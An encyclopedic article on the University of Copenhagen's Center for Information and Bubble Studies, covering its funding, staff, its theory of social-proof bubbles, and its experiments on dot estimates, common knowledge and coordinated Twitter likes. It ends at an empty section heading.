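# The Center for Information and Bubble Studies at the University of Copenhagen

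## What is the center, who paid for it, and who has worked there?

The Center for Information and Bubble Studies (CIBS) is a small research center at the University of Copenhagen. The philosopher Vincent F. Hendricks founded it in 2015 with a grant from the Carlsberg Foundation, the Danish research foundation that controls the Carlsberg brewery, and he still directs it. Its researchers study how groups come to believe or do things that their members' own information does not support. They define a bubble as an often irrational way of combining a group's beliefs, preferences or actions, driven by social proof (treating what others say or do as evidence of what is true or right) and by particular market conditions. The word comes from finance, where an asset in a bubble trades far above its fundamental value. Hendricks's idea was that opinions, reputations and political programs can form bubbles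 in much the same way. He and his colleagues have studied this through online experiments, Twitter data, computer simulations and mathematical logic, and have written many books about it for general readers.

### The grant and the opening

The University of Copenhagen announced the award on March 3, 2015, in *New Centre for Information and Bubble Studies* (2015). Hendricks received EUR 1.92 million, about DKK 14.5 million, to set up a center at the Faculty of Humanities and run it for five years. That is about EUR 384,000 a year, enough for a few junior researchers.

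Flemming Besenbacher, the foundation's chairman, backed the project for its interdisciplinary approach to basic research in the humanities and its promise of practical effects. He called it a pivotal example of "Scientific Social Responsibility", a play on "corporate social responsibility", and thought Hendricks's unusual background would make him an excellent director. The dean of the faculty, Ulf Hedetoft, welcomed the generous, long-term grant for a project he considered innovative and highly relevant, and praised the preparatory work. Both comments come from a congratulatory press notice, so they are weak evidence of how the foundation judged the proposal against its rivals.

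Hiring began at once with *Two PhD scholarships at The Center for Information and Bubble Studies (CIBS)*, which advertised two three-year posts starting on September 1, 2015, or as soon as possible after that. On September 3, *New centre to study likes, retweets and upvotes*, an article in the university's independent newspaper, the University Post, reported that the center was starting up that autumn. By December, the official opening was planned for early 2016 in the Department of Media, Cognition and Communication, now the Department of Communication.

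### What it set out to do

Hendricks wanted the center first to uncover the structure and dynamics of bubbles wherever they occur, in markets, politics, social life or science. He then wanted it to find ways to intervene in malignant bubbles, such as an unjustified Twitter storm, and to recommend ways to encourage benign ones, such as a bubble that promotes public health or understanding between cultures. The University of Copenhagen said the center would combine philosophy, economics, mathematics, logic, information theory, social psychology and behavioral studies.

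The advertisement for the PhD posts describes how the center's seven disciplines were meant to fit together. Researchers would start with the main economic models of bubbles and apply them to other "markets", in which people compete for social capital, fame, recognition or the acceptance of an opinion. They would work out the formal structure of these markets, test it with simulations and experiments, and draw recommendations from the results. The project rested on the claim that bubbles are fundamentally "information control problems", which arise when people who reason together, and who are prone to groupthink and to following the herd, handle poor information badly in market conditions that favor a boom.

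The two posts matched this design. One was for an economist, preferably with some training in the mathematics of bubble formation and herd behavior. The other was for someone trained in formal methods of representing knowledge, such as dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge and belief change with new information, or judgment aggregation theory, which studies how individual judgments combine into a group judgment. The university expected both fellows to be present daily and to work with computer scientists, social psychologists and behavioral scientists.

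Hendricks divided the research into four work packages, as the University Post reported:

- formal modeling
- empirical studies
- mechanism design, which in economics means designing rules under which people's own choices lead to a result the designer wants
- science communication and public impact

The center's plan gave communication its own work package, equal in standing to the modeling and the experiments, which is unusual for a center of basic research. Hendricks took that part of the plan seriously, and his books and newspaper articles now far outnumber the center's experimental papers.

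The Carlsberg Foundation paid for only part of the announced project. In the university's news item *Center for Information and Bubble Studies is growing* (December 2015), Hendricks described the project as a "three-legged creature". The foundation was funding one leg, fundamental research. The other two, one on bubbles in science and one on how to intervene in bubbles of public opinion or health, were to be funded by other private funders, who had shown an interest but had not yet committed any money.

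### Hendricks before the center

Hendricks worked in logic before he studied bubbles. According to his CV at the University of Copenhagen, he took his PhD there in 1997 and a higher doctorate at Aalborg University in 2004. He taught at Roskilde University from 2000, became professor of formal philosophy there in 2006, and moved to Copenhagen with the same title in 2009.

His field was formal epistemology, the mathematical study of knowledge and belief. *The Convergence of Scientific Knowledge* (2001) combined logics of knowledge and time with formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with whether an inquirer who keeps receiving data will eventually reach the right hypothesis and keep it. In *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* (2006) he tried to connect this mathematical work with the ordinary philosophical debate about what knowledge is. From 2005 until 2015, the year the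 center began, he was editor-in-chief of *Synthese*, a journal of epistemology, logic and the philosophy of science.

Around 2011 he started to write about how information affects groups. He and Pelle G. Hansen published *Oplysningens blinde vinkler* (2011), roughly "the blind spots of enlightenment", a critique of the information society. With Jan Lundorff-Rasmussen he wrote *Nedtur!* (2012), a philosophical account of the financial crisis. *Infostorms* (2014), published in English with Hansen, covers how people go wrong by following one another and how that affects democracy. The center's program, which treats opinions as assets that can be overbought, largely combines his work on information in groups with his work on the financial crisis.

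Hendricks had tried the combination once before the grant. In November 2013, he and David Budtz Pedersen argued that a decade of heavy investment in cognitive neuroscience might be a "science bubble", in a university press release that the website Innovation Toronto reposted. They said that many neuroscience publications seemed to lack the statistical power to support their findings, and that research funding incentives were pulling scientists in the same direction. The promises made and the money spent on them could then stop reflecting the value of the results. "Science bubbles" became one of the research areas for which Hendricks was still seeking funds in December 2015.

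### The researchers

PhD fellow Laurs Randbøll Leth had the project closest to the original economic design. He had degrees in mathematics and economics and some experience of risk management in private banking. The university introduced his project in *The Bubble-Mathematics of Economy* (March 2016). Economists describe financial bubbles at the level of the market, with statistical models of how prices develop over time, and at the level of individual traders, by asking what they must know or believe about one another before they will trade at all. Leth wanted to connect the two levels, look for social proof and herding in the run-up to a crash, and find early warning signs that investors could use. Peter Norman Sørensen of the Department of Economics supervised him jointly with Hendricks.

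Rasmus K. Rendsvig, a logician, has been at the center longer than any other researcher whose dates are on record, except Hendricks. His early work there was pure formal modeling. *Metrics for Formal Structures* (2017) is about ways to measure the distance between Kripke models, which logicians use to represent what agents know and how that changes. The center paid for part of his contribution, and the Swedish Research Council paid for the rest through the project "Knowledge in a Digital World", led by Erik J. Olsson. By 2023 Rendsvig had turned to social media data and simulations, still under the center's name.

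Robin Engelhardt, a postdoctoral researcher from November 2016 to August 2019, did most of the work on the experiments. According to his University of Copenhagen profile, he has a doctorate in mathematical biology and complex systems from the Niels Bohr Institute and a degree in comparative literature, and he spent years as a science journalist at Danish newspapers. His task was to build online experiments that measure how much bubbles depend on social information and how much on factual information. *The Wisdom and Persuadability of Threads* (Engelhardt, Hendricks and Stærk-Østergaard, 2020) describes how earlier guesses in an online thread influence later ones. Jacob Stærk-Østergaard was responsible for the statistical methods, and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen helped to implement the experiments. Engelhardt has since moved to the university's Department of Food and Resource Economics, where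 he teaches responsible conduct of research and the philosophy of science.

Two more PhD fellows joined in January 2017, both with Carlsberg funding, according to the university's *New PhDs at MCC* (2017). Mads Vestergaard studied how digital media shape political opinion, especially the mechanisms behind political bubbles, conspiracy stories and "post-factuality", a condition in which facts lose their influence on politics. He also co-wrote books about fake news with Hendricks. Joachim S. Wiewiura worked on misinformation and polarization in the public sphere, and on the history of the public sphere as an idea. Their arrival moved the center somewhat from the mathematics of markets toward political theory and media studies.

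Laura Jahn worked at the center in the years after the first grant. In *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, Jahn and Rendsvig (2023) searched a month of Danish political tweets for groups of accounts that might be acting together. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when a platform makes sharing slightly harder. Hendricks co-wrote the second paper, as did Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University. Hendricks has been a visiting professor at Indiana and several other universities.

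Camilla Mehlsen has worked with the center mainly on books. Mehlsen and Hendricks (2019) edited a 191-page Danish volume that the center published, and they later wrote a book together about the large technology companies.

### The plan to grow, and what came of it

In December 2015 Hendricks had two PhD fellows and expected his first two postdocs in the spring. The Carlsberg grant would pay for two more of each, bringing the total to eight junior posts. He told the university's news service that if the other funders contributed, that number would double within two or three years to eight PhD fellows and eight postdocs. The center would then have 25 to 30 people, including the core group, research associates and affiliates.

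The center probably never came close to the sixteen junior researchers Hendricks hoped to employ at one time. University notices, staff profiles and the affiliations on papers place seven researchers there besides Hendricks between 2016 and 2025, though not all at once: Leth, Rendsvig, Engelhardt, Vestergaard, Wiewiura, Stærk-Østergaard and Jahn. Seven is a minimum, since some early hires and the associated researchers and students of 2015 are poorly documented, and a generous count of affiliates might once have been much larger. But even fourteen people spread over ten years would be fewer than sixteen at once. The papers also point to a small group, since the 2020 study of threads and the friction study each have three authors from the center, and the study of Twitter likes has two.

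### Money and activity since 2020

The five years of Carlsberg funding ended around 2020, and there is no known public announcement of a renewal or a second major funder. Hendricks's CV lists the original grant of DKK 14.4 million and no later one for the center, but its list of awards stops in 2016, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was none. Jahn and colleagues name no funder for their work on friction.

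The university may now fund the center itself. Hendricks said in 2015 that he planned to keep raising outside money and that the faculty would absorb the center "in due time". His chair is six years older than the grant and never depended on it, and the 2023 paper on Twitter likes includes the Department of Communication in the center's address. A center can keep running at little extra cost with a director in a permanent post, one or two doctoral students and a departmental address. This is an inference that neither Hendricks nor the university has publicly confirmed.

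The center still exists. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Vincent F. Hendricks*, a speaker's page for a 2026 event, lists Hendricks as the center's director. In November 2025 the university publicized research from the center in *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025), with Jahn and Hendricks as spokespeople. The research article, published in *npj Complexity* in 2025, grew out of the friction study that Jahn and her co-authors first circulated in July 2023.

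Most of the recent output is Hendricks's own writing. His University of Copenhagen profile lists eight works from 2025 and 2026, and the friction article is the only one he wrote with other researchers from the center. The other seven are three books, a short piece on misinformation, and three articles for the Danish magazine *Ræson* on technology companies, democracy and AI. One of the books, *Sucker Nation* (2026), is a peer-reviewed academic title from Springer. Another, *Det helt nødvendige* (2025), is about finding balance in life.

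Jahn and Hendricks have announced one plan for new empirical work, a test of their friction proposal on real users. They hope a large social media company will help. If none does, they intend to use simulated platforms built for research.

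## What does the center mean by a bubble, and does the idea work outside finance?

In a financial bubble, an asset's price far exceeds its fundamental value, which is roughly the income an owner could expect from keeping it. For a share, that income is its future dividends. A buyer who pays much more than this can profit only by selling to someone who will pay even more. Hendricks (2015) uses the Dutch tulip trade as an example in *If we over-invest in the social media bubble*. In 1637 a single bulb could cost ten times the yearly income of a skilled craftsman.

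Hendricks puts much of the blame for bubbles on liquidity, the supply of money ready to be spent. He wrote in The Conversation in January 2014 that when credit is easy, too much money chases too few assets, and good and bad assets alike rise to prices that cannot last. He thinks something similar happens when attention takes the place of money.

### Trading in likes

In Hendricks's account, people who post, comment and press "like" are investing time and effort and expect something in return. The parts of the analogy correspond roughly as follows.

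| In a financial market | On social media |
|---|---|
| Asset | An opinion, a post, a cause or a person's reputation |
| Investment | Time and effort spent on posts, comments and likes |
| Price | The number of people who appear to endorse the asset |
| Liquidity | The huge supply of likes, upvotes and retweets |
| Return | Visibility, sympathy, status, influence or respect |
| Fundamental value | No agreed equivalent |

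When many users put their likes into a few assets, the result can be fame, panic or a flame war. One of Hendricks's examples is #myNYPD, a publicity campaign by the New York police that backfired on Twitter.

Opinions and likes change roles in this market. In his 2014 article Hendricks treats an opinion as an asset, and soon afterwards treats everyday opinions as the liquidity that chases political and cultural ideas. In 2015 a like is something users invest, part of the market's liquidity, and also the return on a selfie. This does little harm in a newspaper article, but anyone building a mathematical model would first have to decide whether a like is an investment, liquidity or a return.

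### The definition

According to the University Post, the center formally defines a bubble as any "(often) irrational way of collectively aggregating" what people believe, prefer or do, provided that it arises from social proof and "determinate market conditions." Aggregating here means turning many separate judgments into one group result, as a bestseller list or a vote does. The definition does not mention price or value.

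"Market conditions" is the vaguest part. In his November 2015 article, Hendricks replaced it with an environment conducive to bubbles, such as the internet. That is close to circular, but he also lists some warning signs: posts that beg for likes, platforms that make this easy, trolls, and users who expect a quick return in fame or money.

Social proof is easier to identify because researchers can measure it. Hendricks and Hansen (2016) open *Infostorms* with an experiment that Muchnik and colleagues published in *Science* in 2013. Muchnik's team worked with a news discussion site to give new comments an upvote, a downvote or, as a control, no vote. They followed 101,281 comments over five months. A single upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to add another and raised the comment's average rating by 25%, even though the researchers had added that first vote regardless of the comment's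 quality.

Malignant and benign bubbles work in the same way and differ only in their effects. Hendricks (2016), in *Bubbles are more than you think*, classes radicalization as malignant, and climate awareness and democratic initiatives as benign. People in a benign bubble may therefore hold a true belief because others hold it, which is a poor reason. Anyone who wants to encourage such a bubble must first decide which beliefs deserve encouragement.

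### How it differs from a filter bubble

The center's concept differs from the filter bubble, a term made famous by the activist and writer Eli Pariser. A filter bubble forms when a platform, to keep users engaged, mostly shows them content they already agree with, so a person can be in one without copying anybody. The center's concept is about what people do once they see how others have judged. A crowd can form this kind of bubble even when everyone reads the same front page. Hendricks himself blurred the distinction in 2014 when he listed filter bubbles among the everyday kinds of bubble.

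The evidence for filter bubbles was disputed when Chitra and Musco reviewed it in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019). Researchers had observed clusters of like-minded users but had little direct evidence that algorithms created them. Chitra and Musco simulated opinions on networks taken from Twitter and Reddit, with a platform that adjusted the strength of users' connections to reduce disagreement. Changing 40% of the total connection strength increased polarization more than fortyfold. The simulation shows what filtering could do under the model's assumptions.

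### How sensible people go wrong together

Hendricks counts information cascades among the causes of bubbles. In a cascade, people rationally ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1990s, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews later research.

Suppose people decide, one after another, whether to share a news story that is as likely to be true as false. They want to share it only if it is true. Each has one private clue, which is right with probability 2/3. They see what earlier people decided, but not the clues behind those decisions. When the evidence is tied, they follow their own clue.

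Ann decides first and has only her own clue, so her decision reveals it. Bob weighs Ann's clue against his own. If the two agree, he does what she did. If they conflict, the evidence is tied and he follows his own. Either way, his decision reveals his clue too.

Suppose Ann and Bob both shared the story, and the third person, Carol, has a clue that it is false. She knows of two clues in favor and one against. If the story is true, the probability of that combination is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. If it is false, the probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/27. The story is therefore twice as likely to be true as false, and Carol shares it against her own clue. She would also have shared it with a favorable clue, so the fourth person, Dan, learns nothing from her decision. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carol, so a thousand people may end up sharing the story on the basis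 of two clues.

Ann and Bob are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their clues cancel out, and Carol and Dan start again as if they were first. Only a matching pair can start a cascade, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is 1/9 divided by 5/9, or 1 in 5.

That is better than one person alone, who errs 1 time in 3, but it wastes nearly everything the group knows. If 101 people pooled their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand. The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on how people break ties. If Bob tosses a coin when the evidence is tied, he may agree with Ann by luck, and the chance is 2 in 7, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula for that case.

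Cascades are also fragile. If a fact-checker publishes a clue of the same quality against the story, the next person with an unfavorable clue counts two on each side and goes back to following their own clue. One modest piece of news can end a long run of agreement, which is the nearest thing in this theory to a bubble bursting.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which finance professionals followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals. They also cite an experiment with separate copies of one online music market, where users could see earlier downloads. Different songs often became popular in different copies.

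The model fits likes better than stock purchases. Liking a post is as easy for the ten-thousandth user as for the first, whereas every purchase on a stock exchange tends to push up the price and gives a doubter more reason to sell. Cascades also depend on people having only a few options, as they do with a like button. When people can choose from a continuous range, their actions usually reveal small differences in their private evidence, so others can keep learning from them.

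Everyone in the example reasons perfectly, so if the center wants to call the outcome irrational, the word has to apply to how the group combines its information.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly think most others accept it. Lütz and Wardil (2024) describe two classic cases in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*. After a difficult lecture, nobody asks a question, and each student concludes that the others understood. At a party, first-year students drink heavily without enjoying it because they think everyone else approves.

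This differs from a cascade, though the two are easily confused because people act alike in both. Carol changes her mind after seeing what Ann and Bob chose, and thinks the story is probably true. The students are still confused, and are mistaken only about one another. Their silence can also begin all at once, while a cascade needs people to choose in order. An anonymous poll would be enough to end the silence in the lecture hall, but a poll of Carol and those who chose after her would show that they believe the story. Only new evidence about the story could change that.

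Philosophers disagree about whether people in this situation are irrational. *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance* argues that perfectly rational people can end up in it. Critics reply that people in the standard cases have reasons to doubt their conclusions about others but fail to act on those reasons.

Hendricks sometimes stretches the term. In his 2015 article he applies it to ordinary speculation by day traders, who do not care what a stock is worth as long as they think others believe in it. But a day trader may be right about what others believe, and then the only thing anyone might be ignorant of is the company's accounts.

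Hendricks used the concept more carefully in *Informational pathologies and interest bubbles*, written with Joachim Wiewiura, one of the center's PhD fellows. They argue that some network structures encourage pluralistic ignorance or common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Either state can produce a strong public signal, and they think such signals may fuel "interest bubbles" that change what the public discusses.

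### "Infostorms" and "Science Bubbles"

The two papers that applied these ideas outside markets both predate the center. Hansen, Hendricks and Rendsvig (2013) published "Infostorms" in the journal *Metaphilosophy* almost two years before the Carlsberg grant. They brought together cascades, pluralistic ignorance and belief polarization, in which people's views move toward extremes, and proposed that modern information technology may amplify all three. They called the result an infostorm and presented this hypothesis as a reason for further research.

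The book of the same name has one chapter on polarization and another on bubbles. In the preface to the second edition, Hendricks and Hansen write that the center's funding was based in large part on the first edition's research agenda. Rendsvig later joined the center. Hansen was at Roskilde University when that edition appeared.

Budtz Pedersen and Hendricks applied the bubble analogy to research funding in *Science bubbles* (2014), the paper behind their November 2013 press release. David Budtz Pedersen, who was then based at another Copenhagen group, the Humanomics Research Centre, gives a short version of the argument in *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding* (2014). A science bubble needs too much grant money in too few fields, as well as speculators, in this case researchers and laboratory managers who follow the fashion. Pluralistic ignorance can then keep the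 bubble going. Every scientist and official may privately doubt a program but assume that everyone else is convinced, so the grants continue.

He mainly suspects neuroscience of being a bubble. The field had just won almost €1 billion from the European Commission for the Human Brain Project, an attempt to build a computer replica of the brain. He cites a review in which the average neuroscience study had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. He adds that a drug company could reproduce only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies.

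These figures are good evidence that much published research was unreliable, but not that there was a bubble. Cancer research had the same trouble, though he did not suspect it of being a bubble, and he offers no survey of what scientists privately thought, which a claim of pluralistic ignorance requires. He also named artificial intelligence among the fields attracting massive investment and tremendous expectations. It has since achieved far more than most scientists expected in 2014, so heavy spending and high hopes are not enough to identify a bubble in advance. His practical advice, that funders should spread their money over competing theories, is sound even if there was no bubble.

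The center took its main concept from finance but has done little work on financial markets. The only known project devoted to them is Laurs Leth's doctoral project on early warning signs of crashes. In its other work, the center mostly uses finance as a source of terms.

### Can there be a bubble without a price?

Economists disagree about what a bubble is, even where prices exist. *Bubbles as violations of efficient time-scales* (Sohn and Sornette, 2017) collects many conflicting definitions. Some economists look only at prices and count any doubling followed by a halving as a bubble. Many compare price with value, which requires a theory of what the right price would have been. Others include a cause in the definition, such as buyers' hope of reselling at a profit.

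The center's definition also includes a cause, social proof. Sohn and Sornette object that definitions of this sort are too narrow, because the same overpricing might arise in some other way. The center's definition is also too broad. People who pick a busy restaurant, or take a medicine because most doctors recommend it, are relying on social proof under market conditions, and they are often right to do so, but the words "often irrational" do not exclude them from the definition.

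It is also uncertain whether one mechanism explains bubbles in both finance and opinion. A 2025 survey of bubble theory by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reports that overvaluation is hard to produce in models where every trader is rational, but arises readily when some traders trust their own information too much or expect recent price rises to continue. In a cascade, by contrast, people use too little of their own information. Overconfidence can inflate prices, but Bikhchandani and colleagues show that it can also improve a group's opinion, because an overconfident person may act on private information that others would have ignored.

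The most serious difficulty, marked by the empty cell in the table, is that an opinion has no agreed fundamental value and no date by which it must prove right or wrong. Nobody knows exactly what a share is worth, but companies pay dividends or fail to, and loans fall due. Hendricks wrote in 2014 that opinion bubbles may burst suddenly or deflate gradually. If both count, any topic people lose interest in will look like a former bubble.

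Hendricks argues that financial assets do not need a fundamental value either. It is enough that everyone believes that everyone else believes in them. This makes markets and opinions more alike, but without some standard of value, nobody can say that a price or a reputation is too high, as Hendricks often does. Sohn and Sornette define bubbles without fundamental value, as periods when a market takes longer than usual to absorb information. But their definition relies on something that can be measured in prices, and the center has no equivalent for opinions in general.

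The center's later work proposes a version for politics, in which a news item replaces the asset, media attention replaces the price, and political substance, meaning the item's bearing on a real social problem, replaces fundamental value. Denmark's 2016 "jewelry law", which let police confiscate refugees' valuables, drew worldwide outrage, but police used the power four times in its first year. The same package made some refugees wait up to three years before they could apply for family reunification, and few people noticed. This striking mismatch can be described without any theory of markets. Political parties also disagree about which problems matter most, so they will often disagree about which items are bubbles.

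A better defense starts from the center's stated subject, groups that believe things their members' own information does not support. Researchers can compare what a group concluded with what its members would have concluded by pooling their private evidence, as in the example of the 101 clues. This is practical in a laboratory because the experimenters know the right answer and control what each person sees, as they did when the center asked people to guess the number of dots in an image. With a Twitter storm, researchers usually know neither what evidence each user had nor what the right reaction would have been.

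## What have its experiments and data studies found?

The center's clearest evidence on how people use one another's judgments comes from an experiment in which participants estimated a number of dots. It tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined estimate to be more accurate than most individual estimates. Crowds do well when people's errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out. Earlier experiments had found that when people can see previous answers, they sometimes start to share an error and sometimes correct one another.

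### Guessing dots

Engelhardt and colleagues recruited 6,196 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected 11,748 estimates. Participants had one minute to guess how many dots an image contained (55, 148, 403 or 1,097) and earned a dollar if they came within 10%. They guessed one after another in threads. In the control threads, they saw only the image. In other threads, they also saw the previous guess or the previous three or nine, and in the manipulated threads, they saw the highest guess so far or the three or nine highest.

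The table gives the median, or middle, guess in some of these threads, because a few extremely high guesses can make the mean useless. In the control thread for 55 dots, the median was exactly right, but such guesses raised the mean to about 2,361.

| Dots in the image | No guesses visible | Last nine guesses visible | Nine highest guesses visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| 148 | 140 | 153 | 210 |
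| 403 | 300 | 400 | 887.5 |
| 1,097 | 657 | 999 | 3,410 |

People working alone guessed far too low on the hard images. Seeing the last nine guesses brought the median close to the true number, and the remaining error at every difficulty could be chance. With 1,097 dots, a guess of 999, the median, would have won the bonus, but only 14% of the people in that thread won it. Seeing the nine highest guesses pushed the median to three times the true number. With 55 dots, other people's guesses made little difference, but with 148, seeing the nine highest raised the median from 140 to 210.

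In the control threads, people guessed using only their own information. On the two hardest images, every thread that displayed the last three or nine guesses ended nearer to the truth than its control, so copying alone did not create a bubble there. The large errors appeared when the experimenters chose which guesses people saw. The result therefore counts more against selective feeds than against social proof itself.

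Engelhardt and colleagues also gave each participant a persuadability score, which estimates how strongly the visible guesses affected that person's own. They first combined the visible guesses into an average that gave almost no weight to absurd ones. They then assumed that each thread contained between two and five styles of response, each with its own version of this equation:

log(guess ÷ true number) = α + β × log(average visible guess ÷ true number)

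A person's score is the average of the β values, weighted by the probability that the person belonged to each style. If the visible guesses double, someone with a score of 0 keeps the same guess, someone with a score of 1 doubles theirs, and someone with a score of 0.5 raises it by about 41%. Scores were higher when the image was more difficult and when more guesses were visible. In the hardest thread with nine recent guesses, most people scored around 0.5, a compromise between their own view and the crowd's. People divided more sharply in the manipulated threads, where some followed the inflated guesses and others ignored them.

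Engelhardt and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the score. Each person guessed only once per image, so someone whose own estimate happened to match the visible guesses looks persuadable even if they ignored those guesses.

A larger problem is that most conditions had only one thread. Each guess influences the next, so a thread of 470 people is closer to one observation of how a thread develops than to 470. The few repeated conditions suggest that chance matters. Two long threads with 1,097 dots and one recent guess shown ended with medians of 650 and 750. Three short manipulated threads with 403 dots, the longest with 64 people, had medians of 90, 400 and 600. The difference between 999 and 3,410 is too large to dismiss as chance, but more threads are needed to test the smaller differences.

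The benefit of seeing other guesses may also depend on the task. People underestimate large numbers of dots, and a few high guesses pull the others upward. Even when people saw only the highest guess so far, the median guess for 1,097 dots moved closer to the truth, to 800 in one short thread and 1,062.5 in another. Where people tend to guess too high, this pull would make a crowd less accurate. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that social influence is at least as strong on emotional and political questions, but they tested only dot estimates.

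### Coffee or the office

Engelhardt also worked with Bolander and Nicolet, of the Technical University of Denmark, to study whether people can tell shared knowledge from common knowledge (*The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, 2020). Shared knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, and perhaps that everyone knows that everyone knows it, up to some finite depth. In common knowledge, this series never ends.

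In their game, the Canteen Dilemma, two players take buses to work and arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time, and they cannot talk before choosing where to go. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet for coffee in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. If one player goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both receive a heavy penalty.

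The safe strategy follows from working backward from 9:00, when a player has to choose the office. A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrived at 9:00 and went to the office. A mismatch is far worse than a missed coffee, so the safe choice at 8:50 is also the office. At 8:40 both players certainly have time for coffee, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and gone to the office by the same reasoning, so the player should go there too. The same argument applies to 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10.

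The players can be sure of avoiding a mismatch only if both always choose the office. Suppose one player intends to go to the canteen at 8:20. To rule out a mismatch, the other must go there at 8:30, the first must go there at 8:40, and so on until someone has to go to the canteen at 9:00.

Players who arrive earlier have more levels of shared knowledge. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both players are in time. A player who arrives at 8:30 also knows that the colleague knows this. Each further ten minutes adds one level, but no arrival is early enough to give a player every level.

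Of the 802 participants, 680 played online for up to ten rounds, starting with a bonus of $10. After each choice, they stated how certain they were that their colleague had chosen the same. A player who was always very certain lost two cents when both chose the office, one cent for a shared coffee and $9.21 for a mismatch. Two players who always chose the office would each keep $9.80. Two who always went to the canteen before 9:00 could each keep up to $9.90, but in one round out of six, on average, one would arrive at 8:50 and the other at 9:00. The chance of avoiding that for ten rounds is about 16%.

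The online participants kept an average of $2.36. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any bonus left. Players chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50. They barely changed these habits over the rounds, even after costly mismatches. The other 122 participants, students who played up to 30 rounds for imaginary money, kept about a quarter of their starting sum.

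The gap between $9.80 and $2.36 exaggerates how badly people reasoned, because under this scoring rule a player loses nearly the whole bonus after a single confident mismatch. Always choosing the office is also a poor strategy against a colleague who goes to the canteen. Someone who had worked out the whole argument but expected an ordinary colleague to want coffee at 8:20 would have been right to go too. The choices alone do not distinguish such players from those who never saw the problem.

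The answers participants gave after the game are better evidence. Bolander and colleagues asked them to imagine agreeing with the colleague beforehand on a time when it would be safe to go to the canteen. About 75% named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that there is no such time. Doubts about the colleague's intelligence cannot explain this, since participants were told to imagine that the two had agreed. Asked another question, 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both had come before 9:00. That figure is weaker evidence, because in everyday speech "common knowledge" means something widely known.

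The experiment shows that people overestimate how far mutual knowledge reaches, one of the mistakes the center blames for bubbles. The experiment does not involve copying. The mistake is often harmless, as players who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80% of the time. Bolander and colleagues suggest that the mistake may even help people cooperate, and point out that real colleagues would phone each other.

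### Who liked what on #dkpol

Other researchers at the center have studied the buying of likes on Twitter, a form of coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which groups of accounts act together, often for pay or by automation, to make content look more popular than it is. In April 2022 they paid $3.85 for 100 likes on a test tweet under #dkpol, the main Twitter hashtag for Danish politics. Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard (2023) report in *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media* that the tweet went to the top of the hashtag's "Top" feed and stayed there for several hours, at least for visitors with a new account or none.

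Jahn and Rendsvig then looked for such groups among the users who liked #dkpol tweets over 30 days from May 25, 2022. Twitter showed only the last 100 accounts to like a tweet, so their program looked every five minutes for tweets that were gaining likes and saved the account numbers before newer likes displaced them. It captured at least 90% of the likes on about 97% of the 6,702 tweets they checked. They put the results in a table with a row for each of 13,243 tweets and a column for each of 47,714 users, with a 1 where the user liked the tweet and a 0 elsewhere.

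They used the strictest possible test, grouping users only if their columns were identical. Fifty groups had at least 50 members. Together these contained 13,018 users, 27% of the total, and the largest had 3,217. As a check, Jahn and Rendsvig had bought likes for six of their own tweets, which were clearly labeled as research tests. The accounts behind those likes fell into groups separate from the other users.

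The other groups are only suspicious, since nobody outside Twitter knows which accounts were acting on instructions. Jahn and Rendsvig argue that large identical groups are unlikely to arise by chance. They assume a 95% probability that any two uncoordinated users match, and multiply it once for each additional member, so a group of 100 has a probability of 0.6%. They call these probabilities fictitious, and the calculation is not persuasive, because most people in the large groups had liked just one tweet. When a political tweet goes viral, thousands of people who otherwise ignore #dkpol may like it and nothing else, which makes their columns identical. The largest group could have formed this way, since its 3,217 users had all liked the same tweet.

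This doubt remains because the bought likes show only that the method can find purchased accounts, not how often it also flags honest ones. The test was also easy, because hardly anyone else had a reason to like a tweet that apologized for being spam. If the researchers had bought likes for a popular tweet, the method would have put the paid accounts and the genuine one-time visitors in the same group.

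Jahn and colleagues got around the lack of ground truth by simulating voters. They programmed honest voters, who judged each post independently and were right more often than not, and dishonest voters, many of whom coordinated. Two versions of their detection program grouped voters with similar records and discarded the suspicious groups. The majority vote was then right far more often. This is a fair test of the program, but only against the kinds of cheating they simulated.

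Outside researchers probably cannot repeat the #dkpol study today. Lee (2024) reported in *You Can No Longer See Users’ ‘Likes’ on X* that X, formerly Twitter, had made likes private in June 2024, so only a post's author can see who liked it. X still describes a way for software to request the accounts that liked a post, but it returns at most 100 accounts per post in total. Even if X answers such requests about other people's posts, repeated checks would no longer recover the rest, so a group of 3,217 could not be detected. The original data remain available to researchers in Harvard's public archive, so others can still test the suspicious groups, for instance by checking whether their likes arrived in sudden bursts.

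### Making sharing harder

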